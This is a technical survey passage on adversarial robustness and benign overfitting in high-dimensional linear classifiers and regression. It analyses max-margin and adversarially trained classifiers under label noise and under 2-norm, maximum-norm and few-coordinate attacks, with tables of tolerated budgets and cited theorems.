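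Raising the dimension enlarges the training margin, which is about √(T/n) for weak signals, but lowers the perturbation budget tolerated on test data by the same factor. With n = 100, a signal strength of 20, a tenth of the labels flipped and a budget of 5, the robust risk stays within a percentage point of η only up to about 133,000 dimensions. The training margin at that point is about 39.5, so one cannot tell from the training data that the classifier is close to its limit.

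When the noise variances are unequal, the total noise variance T replaces the dimension. The general-covariance formula of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi divides the difference between the average score and the adversary's effect by the standard deviation of the noise in the score. This difference is zero at ε = sγ regardless of the standard deviation, so under exact orthogonality the tolerated budget depends on the covariance only through T. The individual variances affect how abruptly the robust risk rises around ε*. For weak signals, the rise extends over a few multiples of √(tr(Σ²)/T), compared with a few units when every variance is one. A low standard risk can therefore come from a narrow spread of test scores, even when their average distance from the boundary is small.

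### How much of this is proved

For Gaussian noise, the risk formula and the limit of adversarial training under 2-norm attacks are exact, and only the values of s and γ are idealised.

A theorem also gives the order of magnitude of ε*. Hashimoto and colleagues bound the alignment of the max-margin classifier above and below by an expression that agrees with sγ up to constant factors. For a fixed noise rate and Gaussian noise of variance one, the bounds require d to be at least of order n², and n and ‖μ‖₂ to exceed certain constants. Their conclusions concern the standard risk, but the bounds also apply to ε* because the tolerated budget under 2-norm attacks equals the alignment. If sγ grows without limit, the robust risk tends to η for budgets below a small multiple of sγ and to one for budgets above a large multiple. The theorem does not determine the risk for budgets between the two multiples,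 and only the idealised calculation places the threshold at sγ.

The idealised margin agrees closely with an exact result. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derive the largest perturbation budget at which clean-label training data remain robustly separable. They assume that n and d grow in proportion and the signal strength stays bounded. For large d/n, their threshold is very nearly √(d/n − 1)·√(1+ρ), while the idealised margin is √(d/n)·√(1+ρ). The two differ by 0.05% when d is a thousand times n.

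In a sample of 100, chance variation in the number of flipped labels matters more than the imperfect orthogonality of the noise. The idealised calculation assumes exactly ten flips, but the actual number is usually between 7 and 13. At signal strength 20 and d = 100,000, the tolerated budget is 8.7 with seven flips and 7.3 with thirteen. The tables therefore show typical values, and individual training sets will differ from them by up to about a tenth. The sample sizes above about 300 in the previous calculation also don't meet the condition that d be at least of order n², so the idealised formula is only an approximation for them, without a matching theorem.

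The published theorem of Chen and colleagues caps the perturbation budget at a constant. But with n fixed, the idealised tolerated budget ε* grows without limit when the signal strength grows faster than d^(1/4). For example, ε* is about 33 when n = 100, d = 1,000,000, the signal strength is 63 and one label in a hundred is flipped. The sharper version of their bound uses near-orthogonality and needs no cap. It covers budgets up to a constant multiple of √ρ·‖μ‖₂, which is the right order of magnitude for small ρ, but it requires a small noise rate and does not determine the constant.

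## When does robustness fail although ordinary overfitting is harmless?

A max-margin classifier can have nearly optimal standard risk and still fail on almost every test point under a perturbation that a classifier pointing along μ would withstand. For Gaussian noise and 2-norm attacks, the standard risk depends on ε*/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the noise in the classifier's normalised score (τ = 1 when every coordinate has variance 1). An adversary, however, must cover the distance ε* itself. It is natural to compare this distance with the signal strength ‖μ‖, because that is the perturbation budget a classifier pointing along μ tolerates. Three situations make ε* large compared with τ but small compared with ‖μ‖: a signal of moderate strength, noise spread over many directions of low variance, and a strong signal with flipped labels.

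### A signal of moderate strength

Suppose every coordinate has variance one. When the pooled signal-to-noise ratio ρ is small, the idealised formula for ε* gives

ε*² ≈ (1−2η)² n‖μ‖⁴/d and (ε*/‖μ‖)² ≈ (1−2η)² n‖μ‖²/d.

The standard risk is close to the label-noise rate η when n‖μ‖⁴/d is large. Withstanding perturbations whose size is a fixed share of the signal strength ‖μ‖ requires n‖μ‖²/d to stay above a constant. The first quantity is larger by a factor of ‖μ‖², so only ordinary overfitting is benign over a wide range of signal strengths, between (d/n)^(1/4) and (d/n)^(1/2).

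The ratio ε*/‖μ‖ is also the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weight vector and μ. In this range, the angle approaches 90 degrees as the dimension grows, but ‖μ‖ grows fast enough that the projection of μ onto the weight vector still increases.

The table uses a signal strength of (d/n)^(3/8), in the middle of the range, with n = 100 and η = 0.1. In the last column, the budget is a quarter of the signal strength. A classifier pointing along μ would have a robust risk of 0.100 in every row.

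| Dimension d | Signal strength | ε* | ε* as a share of signal strength | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 37% | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| 10^6 | 31.6 | 7.5 | 24% | 0.100 | 0.694 |
| 10^8 | 177.8 | 24.8 | 14% | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 10^10 | 1,000 | 79.5 | 8% | 0.100 | 1.000 |

This failure also occurs without the idealisation. Hashimoto and colleagues bound the alignment from above and below, up to constants. Their bounds imply that the robust risk tends to one at any budget that is a fixed share of the signal strength, provided that the noise is Gaussian, the noise rate is fixed, d is much larger than n², and the signal lies strictly inside the range.

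Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the same kind of data because their theorem keeps the perturbation budget below a constant while the signal strength grows. The theorem also applies only to classifiers that are weak by the measure used here. It assumes d ≥ Cn‖μ‖², and its proof requires C > 40, so ρ is below 1/40 and the idealised ε* is less than 16% of the signal strength.

The standard risk does not reveal whether a classifier has enough data to be robust. With d = 1,000,000, a signal strength of 20 and a tenth of the labels flipped, 92 examples bring the standard risk to 0.101, but the classifier tolerates perturbations only up to size 3, or 15% of the signal strength. Raising that limit to 40% of the signal strength takes about 1,000 examples and lowers the standard risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

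### Many directions with little noise

The tolerated budget depends on the noise covariance Σ only through its trace T, whereas for weak signals the standard risk depends on tr(Σ²), the squared Frobenius norm of Σ. Spreading the same total variance over more coordinates leaves T unchanged but reduces tr(Σ²).

With T = 100,000, n = 100, a signal strength of 10 and η = 0.1, ε* is 2.4. We then raise the dimension from 100,000 to 10 million and lower each variance in proportion.

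| Dimension d | Variance per coordinate | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 2 | Robust risk, ε = 3 | Robust risk, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.996 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.209 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The extra coordinates make the classifier more robust at a budget of 2 but less robust at a budget of 3. The test scores cluster more tightly around their mean, so fewer points lie near the boundary by chance, but the mean is no further from the boundary. The direction μ has a robust risk of 0.100 in all three rows at a budget of 5, which is half the signal strength.

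Low-variance coordinates are useful for memorising because natural test noise is small along them. But an adversary with a 2-norm budget can perturb an input as far along these coordinates as along any others. The classifier is therefore least reliable in directions where ordinary test data barely vary.

When the variances are equal, this effect is partly a matter of units. Dividing all inputs by 0.1 turns the last row into a problem with noise variance one, signal strength 100 and budgets ten times as large. When the variances differ, no rescaling removes the effect.

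In the example of Cao and colleagues, where the variances decay like k^(−β) with β between ½ and 1, the signal strength needed for a low standard risk does not depend on the dimension. But T grows like d^(1−β), and for a fixed signal and sample size,

ε* ≈ (1−2η)‖μ‖²√(n/T),

which shrinks to zero.

As an example, let β = 0.6, n = 100, η = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ = 1, and suppose the signal lies only in coordinates with variance below 0.01. The budget in the last column is a tenth of the signal strength.

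| Dimension d | T | ε* | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 3,960 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.33 |
| 10^10 | 25,000 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 10^12 | 158,000 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 1.00 |

These dimensions are so large because T grows slowly. In the first row, the dimension must be that large just for the noise vectors of 100 examples to be nearly orthogonal.

The same approximations show how fast the signal strength must grow with the dimension d when n is fixed. The standard risk is low only if ‖μ‖⁴ grows faster than tr(Σ²). To withstand perturbations with a fixed budget, the classifier needs ‖μ‖⁴ of order T. If the budget is instead a fixed fraction of the signal strength, it needs ‖μ‖² of order T. The table gives the resulting powers of d.

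| Decay exponent β | Low standard risk | Fixed budget | Fixed share of signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| 1/2 | 0, with a logarithm | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

When all noise variances are equal, a fixed perturbation budget does not change the order of magnitude of the signal required, as in the theorem of Chen and colleagues. If the variances decay at all, even a fixed budget requires the signal to grow faster than it must for low standard risk. Results for equal-variance noise therefore understate the harm small perturbations do when variances decay.

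### The corresponding result for regression

In linear regression, the gap between the standard and adversarial risks can be unbounded. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* studies the shortest coefficient vector that fits every noisy response exactly. Shifting an input by a distance ε changes the prediction by up to ε times the length of this vector. The adversarial risk is therefore at least the standard risk plus ε² times the vector's expected squared length, and at most twice that sum.

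Let σ² be the variance of the response noise and T′ the total input variance outside a few leading directions. Fitting the noise makes the expected squared length at least of order nσ²/T′. The theorem assumes that σ² is much larger than T′/n, so the length diverges even though the standard risk goes to zero.

The divergence can be very slow. In one of the paper's examples, the input variances are 1/k for k up to exp(n^(3/4)), and σ² is 1/log n. The lower bound on the squared length is then of order n^(1/4)/log n, which is about 2 for a million examples and 36 for a trillion.

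A larger total variance makes regression more robust but classification less robust. In regression, a larger T′ lets the estimator fit the noise with smaller coefficients, which reduces the adversary's effect. In classification, a larger T also shortens the weight vector, roughly in proportion to √(n/T), but the average test score falls faster, in proportion to n/T, so the boundary moves closer to the test points. A regression estimator cannot shrink its predictions like this without increasing its standard risk, because that risk depends on their size, while a classifier's depends only on their sign.

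The failures also have different causes. Without response noise, the regression estimator is a projection of the true coefficients, so its norm is never larger than theirs and it stays robust. Both of the classifier failures described so far occur even with clean labels, because noise in the inputs is enough to turn the weight vector away from μ.

Ridge regression, which penalises long coefficient vectors, does not remove the conflict. Under further conditions on the variances and coefficients, the paper proves that any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded also increases the standard risk by an unbounded factor, compared with using no penalty. The standard risk might still go to zero, but more slowly than it would without the penalty.

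### A strong signal with flipped labels

When the signal is strong and some labels are wrong, ε* levels off because the mislabeled examples end up with about as much total weight as the correctly labeled ones. For T = 100,000, n = 100 and η = 0.1, it levels off at about 42.

Hashimoto and colleagues show this geometrically. The max-margin classifier points towards the weighted average of the signed inputs that lies nearest the origin. The signed inputs of correctly labelled examples are centred at μ, and those of flipped examples at −μ. Let ν be the total weight on the flipped examples. If the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal, the shortest average for a given ν has squared length

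(1−2ν)²‖μ‖² + (T/n)·[(1−ν)²/(1−η) + ν²/η].

For a weak signal the second term dominates. It is smallest at ν = η, where every example has the same weight. For a strong signal the first term dominates and pushes ν towards one half, so that the two centres cancel. The exact minimum is at

ν = (η + 2η(1−η)ρ)/(1 + 4η(1−η)ρ).

At a signal strength of 200, with the same T, n and η, ρ is 40 and ν is 0.47. The nearest average has length 51.6, but its component along μ is only 10.4. The angle between the classifier and μ is 78 degrees, and the tolerated budget is 40.3, a fifth of the signal strength.

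At a perturbation budget of 50, the classifier's robust risk is 1.000, but neither accuracy on an ordinary test set nor robust accuracy on the training set reveals this failure. Correctly labelled test points lie 40 standard deviations from the boundary on average, and the classifier still robustly interpolates all 100 training examples at that budget because their margin is 51.6.

Without flipped labels, ε* would be about 198. To separate the effect of fitting wrong labels from the effect of having them in the sample, we can compare the max-margin classifier with the averaging classifier, which is the sum of the label-weighted inputs. Trained on the same data, including the flipped labels, the averaging classifier has an ε* of 196. It misclassifies all ten flipped examples, so its training error is 10%. For every budget between 44 and 193, its robust risk is within about a tenth of a percentage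 point of the noise rate, while the max-margin classifier's is above 99%.

### How much robustness could any learner achieve?

The averaging classifier does well only when the signal is strong. At a signal strength of 10, with T = 100,000, n = 100, η = 0.1 and noise of variance one, its ε* is 2.45, compared with 2.37 for the max-margin classifier. Whether another learner could do much better depends on how precisely 100 examples determine the direction of μ.

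Dan and colleagues derive the minimax rate, the best rate that any learner can guarantee, for clean Gaussian data. For 2-norm attacks and noise of variance one, let r = 2(‖μ‖ − ε), the distance between the class centres after the adversary moves them as close together as the budget allows. The best learner's robust risk then exceeds the lowest achievable value by about exp(−r²/8)·d/n, up to lower-order terms in r.

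Their learner averages the signed inputs, subtracts the shift that does most to cancel the signal, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the estimated noise covariance. This inverse does not exist when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

The rate is also not valid there, since it comes from an expansion around the optimal direction and assumes that the learner is close to it. For d/n = 1,000, a signal strength of 10 and a budget of 5, the formula gives an excess risk of about 0.004, whereas the averaging classifier trained on clean labels has one of 0.98.

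One step of the proof does hold in any dimension, namely that a classifier's robust excess risk is at least its standard excess risk on data whose centres have moved to ±(1 − ε/‖μ‖)μ. In the same example, this bound is only 0.07 because it allows the adversary to move inputs only along μ, which hardly changes the output of a poorly aligned classifier. The real adversary moves inputs along the classifier's weight vector.

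A symmetry argument gives a sharper limit for d larger than n. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance one, the labels are clean, and the length of μ is known but its direction has a uniform prior. Given the data, the posterior density of a direction depends only on its angle to the average signed input, and falls as that angle grows. The direction of the average therefore minimises the expected robust risk among linear classifiers without an intercept, at every 2-norm budget. No method for choosing such a classifier from the data and the length of μ can do better for all directions of μ at once. A method that also uses other information about μ, for instance that most of its coordinates are zero, might do better.

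Under exact orthogonality, the average of clean examples has a tolerated budget of

‖μ‖√(ρ/(1+ρ)),

which is also the value for the max-margin classifier with clean labels. Someone who knows the clean labels can always flip some at random, so learners with noisy labels face the same limit.

The difference between ‖μ‖ and the max-margin classifier's ε* thus splits into three parts, which the table gives for T = 100,000, n = 100 and η = 0.1. The first is the loss that even the best learner suffers with clean labels because the sample is limited. The second is the averaging classifier's additional loss when a tenth of the labels are wrong. The third is how much more the max-margin classifier loses than the averaging classifier.

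| Signal strength | Lost to the limited sample | Lost by averaging wrong labels | Lost by fitting every label | Remaining ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 57.4 | 35.6 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 155.9 | 40.3 |

At a signal strength of 10, avoiding fitting the wrong labels would help almost not at all. The classifier is fragile because the data don't determine its direction well, and more data or prior knowledge of μ would remedy this. At a signal strength of 200, the data determine the direction well, and nearly all of the loss comes from fitting ten wrong labels.

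Dan and colleagues point out that the excess robust risk of averaging does not generally vanish with more data, because averaging converges to the direction μ even when another direction is more robust. This does not matter here, because μ is the most robust direction for 2-norm attacks and equal variances.

### Do memorised labels create adversarial examples nearby?

Sanyal and colleagues instead argue that fitting noisy labels does harm because test inputs lie close to the mislabelled examples. Their proof needs a training example with a flipped label in each of the small balls that contain the data. If there are N balls, each with probability at least c/N, a random training example falls in a given ball and has a flipped label with probability at least ηc/N. With (N/(ηc))·log(N/δ) training examples, every ball then contains a flipped example with probability at least 1 − δ. A modest sample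 is therefore enough when there are few balls. But high-dimensional noise does not concentrate in a few balls unless their radius is comparable to the length of the noise vectors.

In the two-cloud model, a test point is usually about √(2T) from the nearest flipped example, or 447 for T = 100,000. At a signal strength of 10, the max-margin classifier nevertheless fails at a perturbation budget of 2.4, so the failure cannot be due to test points lying close to the flipped examples it memorised.

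Moving towards a single flipped example is an inefficient attack. On the straight line from a typical test point to that example, the normalised score falls from 2.4 to −32.6 over a distance of 447, so it reaches zero, the decision boundary, after about 30 units. Moving towards a correctly labelled example of the other class works just as well. The optimal attack moves the input slightly towards every training input with the opposite label and away from every one with the same label. It reaches the boundary about thirteen times sooner because the small effects of 100 training examples add up.

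An experiment by Sanyal and colleagues seems to show the same thing, although they interpret it as support for their theorem. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, generated 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to them, flipped some of the labels, and trained a four-layer network until it fitted every label. Apart from the position of the centres, this is the two-cloud model with 784 coordinates. When the Gaussian noise had variance one, the test error stayed near zero over a range of label-noise rates while the adversarial error rose sharply.

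Their adversary could change each pixel by at most 64/255, which limits the 2-norm of a shift to about 7. Two noisy copies of the same image are about 40 apart, so the adversary could not reach a mislabelled training example. They found that the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled ones in the network's last layer, but inputs can be close there and still far apart as images. When the added noise was very small, the network could not fit the wrong labels at all, and both errors stayed low.

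For classifiers in general, the local argument begins to matter once √(2T) is smaller than the signal strength. Then, if each cloud contains a flipped example, no interpolating classifier can tolerate a budget much above √(2T). The linear max-margin classifier fails at a much smaller budget, of order √(T/n).

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, determine the size of the local effect up to constants. They study regression with a smooth unknown function on the unit cube, in a fixed dimension, where an adversary can move each test input by up to a given radius. The worst-case risk of the best interpolating estimator has the same order as that of the best estimator that need not interpolate, plus an extra term. This term is the expected square of the largest response noise among the training points within the adversary's reach, averaged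 over the cube.

The lower bound on that term holds because an estimator that fits a training response exactly is wrong at that input by the full amount of the response's noise, and the adversary can move a nearby test input there. If the estimator only has to come within some distance of each response, that distance is subtracted from the noise, and a loose enough fit does not increase the error's order of magnitude. Peng and Yang also construct interpolating estimators that attain the bound by following a good smooth estimate everywhere except near the training points.

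More data can make robustness worse, an effect called a curse of sample size. When N training points lie within reach of a perturbation and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the largest squared noise among them is about 2σ² log N, which grows with N. When there are almost no points in reach, its average is about σ² times the expected number of them. In ten dimensions, a cube that extends 0.1 in each direction from its centre covers about a ten-millionth of the unit cube, so a million evenly spread examples would put only about 0.1 points in reach on average.

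The same construction works in the two-cloud model with a strong signal. With a signal strength of 200, T = 100,000, n = 100 and η = 0.1, we can modify the averaging classifier to output the recorded label within a distance of 190 of each flipped training input. A typical test point is at least 447 from all those inputs, so a shift of length 190 cannot move it into a modified region. The correctly labelled training points are equally far from the flipped inputs, and their margins under the averaging classifier are about 202.

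This nonlinear classifier robustly interpolates every training label at a budget of 190, and its robust risk is 0.100. No linear classifier can robustly interpolate the same data at any budget above 51.6.

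## How does the answer depend on the norm that bounds the attack?

A p-norm adversary lowers normalised scores by εr, where r = ‖w‖_q/‖w‖₂. For p = 2 this reduction is ε, but for other norms it depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the coordinates. A classifier that memorises labels along high-dimensional noise spreads its weights very widely. If the signal is spread just as widely, the classifier loses little robustness compared with the best possible one. If the signal sits in a few coordinates, the classifier loses nearly all of the robustness that the data would allow under a maximum-norm attack.

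### Why the same budget costs more when p is larger

If all d weights have the same size, r equals d^(1/q − 1/2), which is 1 for p = 2 and √d for the maximum norm. The max-margin classifier is a weighted sum of noisy inputs, so its weights look like Gaussian noise. Having Gaussian weights instead of equal ones changes r only by a constant factor (about 0.8 for the maximum norm). With d = 100,000, a shift of 0.03 in every coordinate has length 9.5 and lowers a normalised score by about 7.6.

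The table gives the budgets that the ordinary max-margin classifier tolerates when n = 100, d = 100,000, η = 0.1, the noise variance is 1 and the signal strength is 20. The dense signal is about 0.063 in every coordinate, and the sparse one is 20 in a single coordinate and zero elsewhere. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖_p, the adversary can move both class centres to the origin, and no classifier does better than a constant guess.

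| Attack norm p | Dense signal: tolerated | Dense signal: limit ‖μ‖_p | Sparse signal: tolerated | Sparse signal: limit ‖μ‖_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 109 | 356 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20 | 8.0 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 0.56 | 20 |
| ∞ | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 20 |

For the dense signal, the limit falls about as fast as the tolerated budget as p increases, and the classifier always withstands between 30% and 50% of the limit. For the sparse signal, the limit stays at 20 while the tolerated budget falls to less than 1/500 of that limit. The sparse signal gives the adversary no such advantage at p = 4/3, because the signal coordinate has by far the largest weight and the adversary does best to put almost its whole budget there, as it would against the best classifier.

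### The best classifier under a maximum-norm attack

The lower bound on robust risk from shifting the class centres holds for any attack norm. If the adversary moves the centres to μ − z and −(μ − z), where z is any vector within the budget, every classifier errs on clean labels with probability at least Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂). The adversary does best by choosing the allowed z nearest to μ. Dan and colleagues, simplifying an earlier result, show that with this z, the linear classifier with direction μ − z attains the bound for any attack norm, because z is also the worst shift against that classifier.

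For the maximum norm, the nearest allowed vector has the coordinates of μ, cut off at ε and −ε. The best weights are therefore

wⱼ = sign(μⱼ) · max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0),

which is μ soft-thresholded at ε. Coordinates with a signal smaller than ε get no weight, since the adversary could reverse their contribution. With s for the length of this vector, the best robust risk on clean labels is Φ(−s). With flipped labels, every classifier has a robust risk of at least η + (1−2η)Φ(−s), and the soft-thresholded classifier exceeds this by at most ηΦ(−s).

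Dobriban and colleagues extend the result to classes of unequal frequency. The same direction with an intercept then gives the best linear classifier, and this classifier is the best of any kind if the signal has a single nonzero coordinate.

For a dense signal with equal coordinates, s = ‖μ‖₂ − ε√d, and for a one-coordinate signal, s = ‖μ‖₂ − ε. Dan and colleagues give an example in which both signals have strength 6, so the two problems are equally easy without an adversary. With an adversary and ε = 6/√d, no classifier does better than chance on the dense signal, while the best robust risk on the sparse signal is about one in a billion when d is large.

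### The robust max-margin classifier is a soft-thresholded average

Adversarial training has to estimate its direction from n noisy examples, and under maximum-norm attacks its limit has the same form as the best classifier. With vᵢ = yᵢxᵢ for the signed inputs, the optimality conditions of Li and colleagues for this limit require

w = Σ aᵢ(vᵢ − εg),

where aᵢ ≥ 0, with aᵢ = 0 unless example i is a support vector. For the maximum norm, gⱼ is the sign of wⱼ if wⱼ is nonzero, and some number between −1 and 1 if wⱼ is zero.

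Let A be the sum of the aᵢ, and let v̄ = Σ(aᵢ/A)vᵢ, a weighted average of the signed inputs. Dividing by A gives wⱼ/A = v̄ⱼ − εgⱼ. If wⱼ is positive, then v̄ⱼ exceeds ε by wⱼ/A. If wⱼ is negative, v̄ⱼ lies below −ε by the corresponding amount, and if wⱼ is zero, v̄ⱼ lies between −ε and ε. Hence

wⱼ/A = sign(v̄ⱼ) · max(|v̄ⱼ| − ε, 0).

The derivation is exact for any training set that a linear classifier can robustly interpolate at budget ε. The resulting classifier differs from the best one only in using v̄ in place of μ. Dobriban and colleagues find the same form, with equal weights on all examples, when the learner minimises the linear loss −y(w·x) on attacked inputs over weight vectors of length at most one. That learner need not fit the flipped labels.

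The effect of thresholding depends on the noise in v̄. With equal weights, each coordinate of v̄ has mean (1−2η)μⱼ and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.1 in the example. A threshold of 0.1 removes 68% of the coordinates that contain only noise, and a threshold of 0.3 removes 99.7%.

The sparse signal contributes about 14 to its coordinate of v̄ (the weights favour flipped examples somewhat), so a threshold of a few tenths removes most of the noise and barely changes the signal. The dense signal contributes only about 0.044 to each coordinate, less than the noise, so thresholding removes both. This happens for every evenly spread signal with ρ below 1, because its size per coordinate is √(ρ/n).

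The next table gives estimates of the alignment and the tolerated maximum-norm budget after training against different budgets. These heuristic estimates assume that weights are equal among correctly labelled examples and equal among flipped ones, and they replace sums over coordinates by their averages.

| Training budget | Dense signal: alignment | Dense signal: tolerated | Sparse signal: alignment | Sparse signal: tolerated |
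|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.032 | 8.0 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 0.037 | 10.4 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.043 | 12.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.053 | 13.6 | 0.23 |

Under ∞-norm attacks, unlike 2-norm attacks, adversarial training changes the limiting classifier and makes it more robust. Training against a larger budget than the test adversary's can help further. With the dense signal and a test budget of 0.03, the estimated robust risk is 0.407 after ordinary training, 0.216 after training against a budget of 0.03, and 0.122 after training against 0.1. Training against 0.2 raises the risk to 0.169, because the loss of alignment outweighs the benefit of a smaller 1-norm.

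With the sparse signal, the tolerated budget rises nearly sevenfold but remains about 1% of what the best classifier withstands. It stays this low because of the flipped labels. An example's own noise vector helps fit its label only on the coordinates that survive the threshold, and at a training budget of 0.2 only about 11,000 of the 100,000 do. Flipped examples then need more weight, and their share of the total rises from 15% to 32%, which cancels more of the signal.

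### Where robust interpolation ends

If some weighted average v̄ of the signed inputs has every coordinate between −ε and ε, then v̄·w ≤ ε‖w‖₁ for every w. At least one example therefore satisfies vᵢ·w ≤ ε‖w‖₁, so no linear classifier robustly interpolates the data. Finding one such average proves that the budget ε is too large.

Put half of the total weight on the flipped examples and half on the others, spread equally within each group. The signal cancels exactly. Each coordinate of the average is then Gaussian noise with variance 1/(λn), where λ = 4η(1−η) and η stands for the actual share of flipped labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, no coordinate exceeds

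√(2 log(d/δ)/(λn))

in absolute value, and robust interpolation is impossible at any larger budget, for every signal. In the example, the largest coordinate of this average is typically about 0.74. For the dense signal, equal weights on all examples give a lower limit of about 0.48.

A counting argument suggests where the true limit lies. For a weak signal, about 2dΦ(−ε√n) coordinates survive the threshold. Fitting n labels, some of them wrong, takes about n adjustable weights, so training should fail when

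2Φ(−ε√n) ≈ n/d, or ε ≈ √(2 log(d/n)/n)

when d is much larger than n. Solving the first equation gives 0.33 for the example. For a strong signal in one coordinate, the noise level of the average rises to 1/√(λn), and the estimate becomes 0.55. The constants in these estimates are heuristic.

A union bound supports the order of magnitude. For a fixed choice of weights, each coordinate of v̄ has standard deviation at least 1/√n, so the probability that every coordinate stays below t/√n in absolute value is at most exp(−2dΦ(−t)). A grid fine enough to represent all choices of weights has about exp(Cn log n) points. When 2dΦ(−t) is much larger than n log n, the union bound shows that every weighted average has a coordinate of at least order t/√n. Robust interpolation is then possible up to a budget of that order, by linear programming duality. If d is at least n^(1+c) for some fixed c > 0, then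 log d and log(d/n) differ by at most a constant factor, and the upper and lower limits agree up to constants. When d is only a constant multiple of n, this argument no longer establishes the dependence on log(d/n).

*Tight bounds for maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifiers* (Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang, 2022) proves a lower bound of order √(log(d/n)/n) on the maximum-norm training margin in a related model. In that model, the inputs come from a single Gaussian centered at the origin, and the labels follow a sparse linear rule with random errors.

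Robust interpolation is the obstacle to robust benign overfitting when the signal is sparse. In the example, robust benign overfitting is impossible at all budgets between about 0.74 and 20, although the best classifier withstands nearly all of them. Robust interpolation is not the obstacle for a dense signal with ρ below 1, because every budget that any classifier can withstand is below 1/√n.

### A ceiling for every classifier that fits the flipped labels

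A classifier trained against a small budget might still tolerate a larger one at test time. Fitting the flipped labels, even without any robustness margin, limits how much larger. Let w fit all the flipped examples, and let ζ be the average of their signed noise vectors yᵢξᵢ. Averaging the inequalities yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > 0 over these examples gives −μ·w + ζ·w > 0. By Hölder's inequality, the tolerated budget satisfies

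μ·w/‖w‖_q < ζ·w/‖w‖_q ≤ ‖ζ‖_p.

Each coordinate of ζ has standard deviation 1/√(ηn), so the ceiling ‖ζ‖_p is of order d^(1/p)/√(ηn) for finite p and about √(2 log d/(ηn)) for the maximum norm. The argument applies to every linear classifier that fits the flipped labels, however it was trained, and does not depend on the signal.

With ten flipped labels and d = 100,000, the ceiling on attack size is about 100 for 2-norm attacks, well above the signal strength of 20. For maximum-norm attacks, it is about 1.4, which is 7% of the largest attack the best classifier can withstand on the sparse signal.

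A learner that is allowed to misclassify the flipped examples does far better on the same data. One such learner averages the signed inputs and soft-thresholds the result at 0.5. In the average, the signal coordinate is about 16, while the largest of the other 99,999 is typically 0.44. Thresholding therefore usually leaves only the signal coordinate nonzero, and the resulting classifier tolerates an attack budget of 20.

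### Risk bounds at the sparse extreme

As the training budget approaches the maximum-norm training margin, the limit of adversarial training approaches the classifier that minimises ‖w‖₁ subject to vᵢ·w ≥ 1. Its usual name is the maximum 1-norm-margin classifier. Stojanovic and colleagues prove that it can overfit benignly without an adversary. When a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, its probability of disagreeing with the clean label is

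√(κ/log(d/n)),

up to a smaller correction, where κ depends only on how the label errors arise. The theorem requires d to be at least a large multiple of n and at most exponential in a small multiple of n^(1/5). The true rule may use at most about n/log⁴(d/n) coordinates. Because the bound holds in both directions, the slow rate is real: squaring d/n lowers the error by only 29%.

This again happens because few coordinates are available for memorising. Minimising the 1-norm favours coordinates where the noise happens to match the labels unusually well. The classifier has to fit all the label errors with on the order of n such coordinates, so their weights stay large enough to disturb new predictions. In the proof, the squared length of this noise part of the weight vector, relative to the signal part, is of order 1/log(d/n).

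A milder preference for sparse weights works better. In *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) study classifiers that minimise ‖w‖_q with q strictly between 1 and 2, which correspond to attack norms p above 2. They assume that the true rule depends on one coordinate. When d is a fixed power of n and q is chosen suitably, the squared distance between the learned and true unit weight vectors falls polynomially in n, at best nearly as fast as 1/n. At q = 1 it falls like 1/log(d/n), and at q = 2 it does not vanish. They also prove that this squared distance is at least of order n/d for every interpolating classifier, so fitting noisy labels leaves some error whichever norm is minimised.

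Neither paper bounds the robust risk, and their single-cloud model places many inputs near the true boundary. The two-cloud model is more forgiving of a poor direction. Carrying the calculation of Stojanovic and colleagues over to it heuristically, with a strong one-coordinate signal, gives an alignment of about

(1−2η)√(log(d/n)/λ).

This alignment is 3.5 in the example, enough for a standard risk of 0.1002. But a classifier pointing along μ has an alignment of 20, and at this extreme a stronger signal no longer helps.

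### Attacks on a few coordinates

An adversary who may change k coordinates by any amount can make any linear classifier with a nonzero weight wrong on every test point, even with k = 1, because changing one coordinate with a nonzero weight can produce any score. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) gives the robust error of linear classifiers as one half, but that is the error of a constant guess. Robust benign overfitting is therefore impossible for linear classifiers under this attack.

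Delgosha and colleagues' nonlinear alternative first discards the coordinates that an adversary could exploit most. It then multiplies each remaining coordinate by its weight, drops the k largest and k smallest products, and classifies by the sign of the sum of the rest. They prove that its robust error approaches the best achievable as the dimension grows, assuming clean labels, known class centres and independent noise coordinates.

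## What changes when the dimension is only a few times the sample size?

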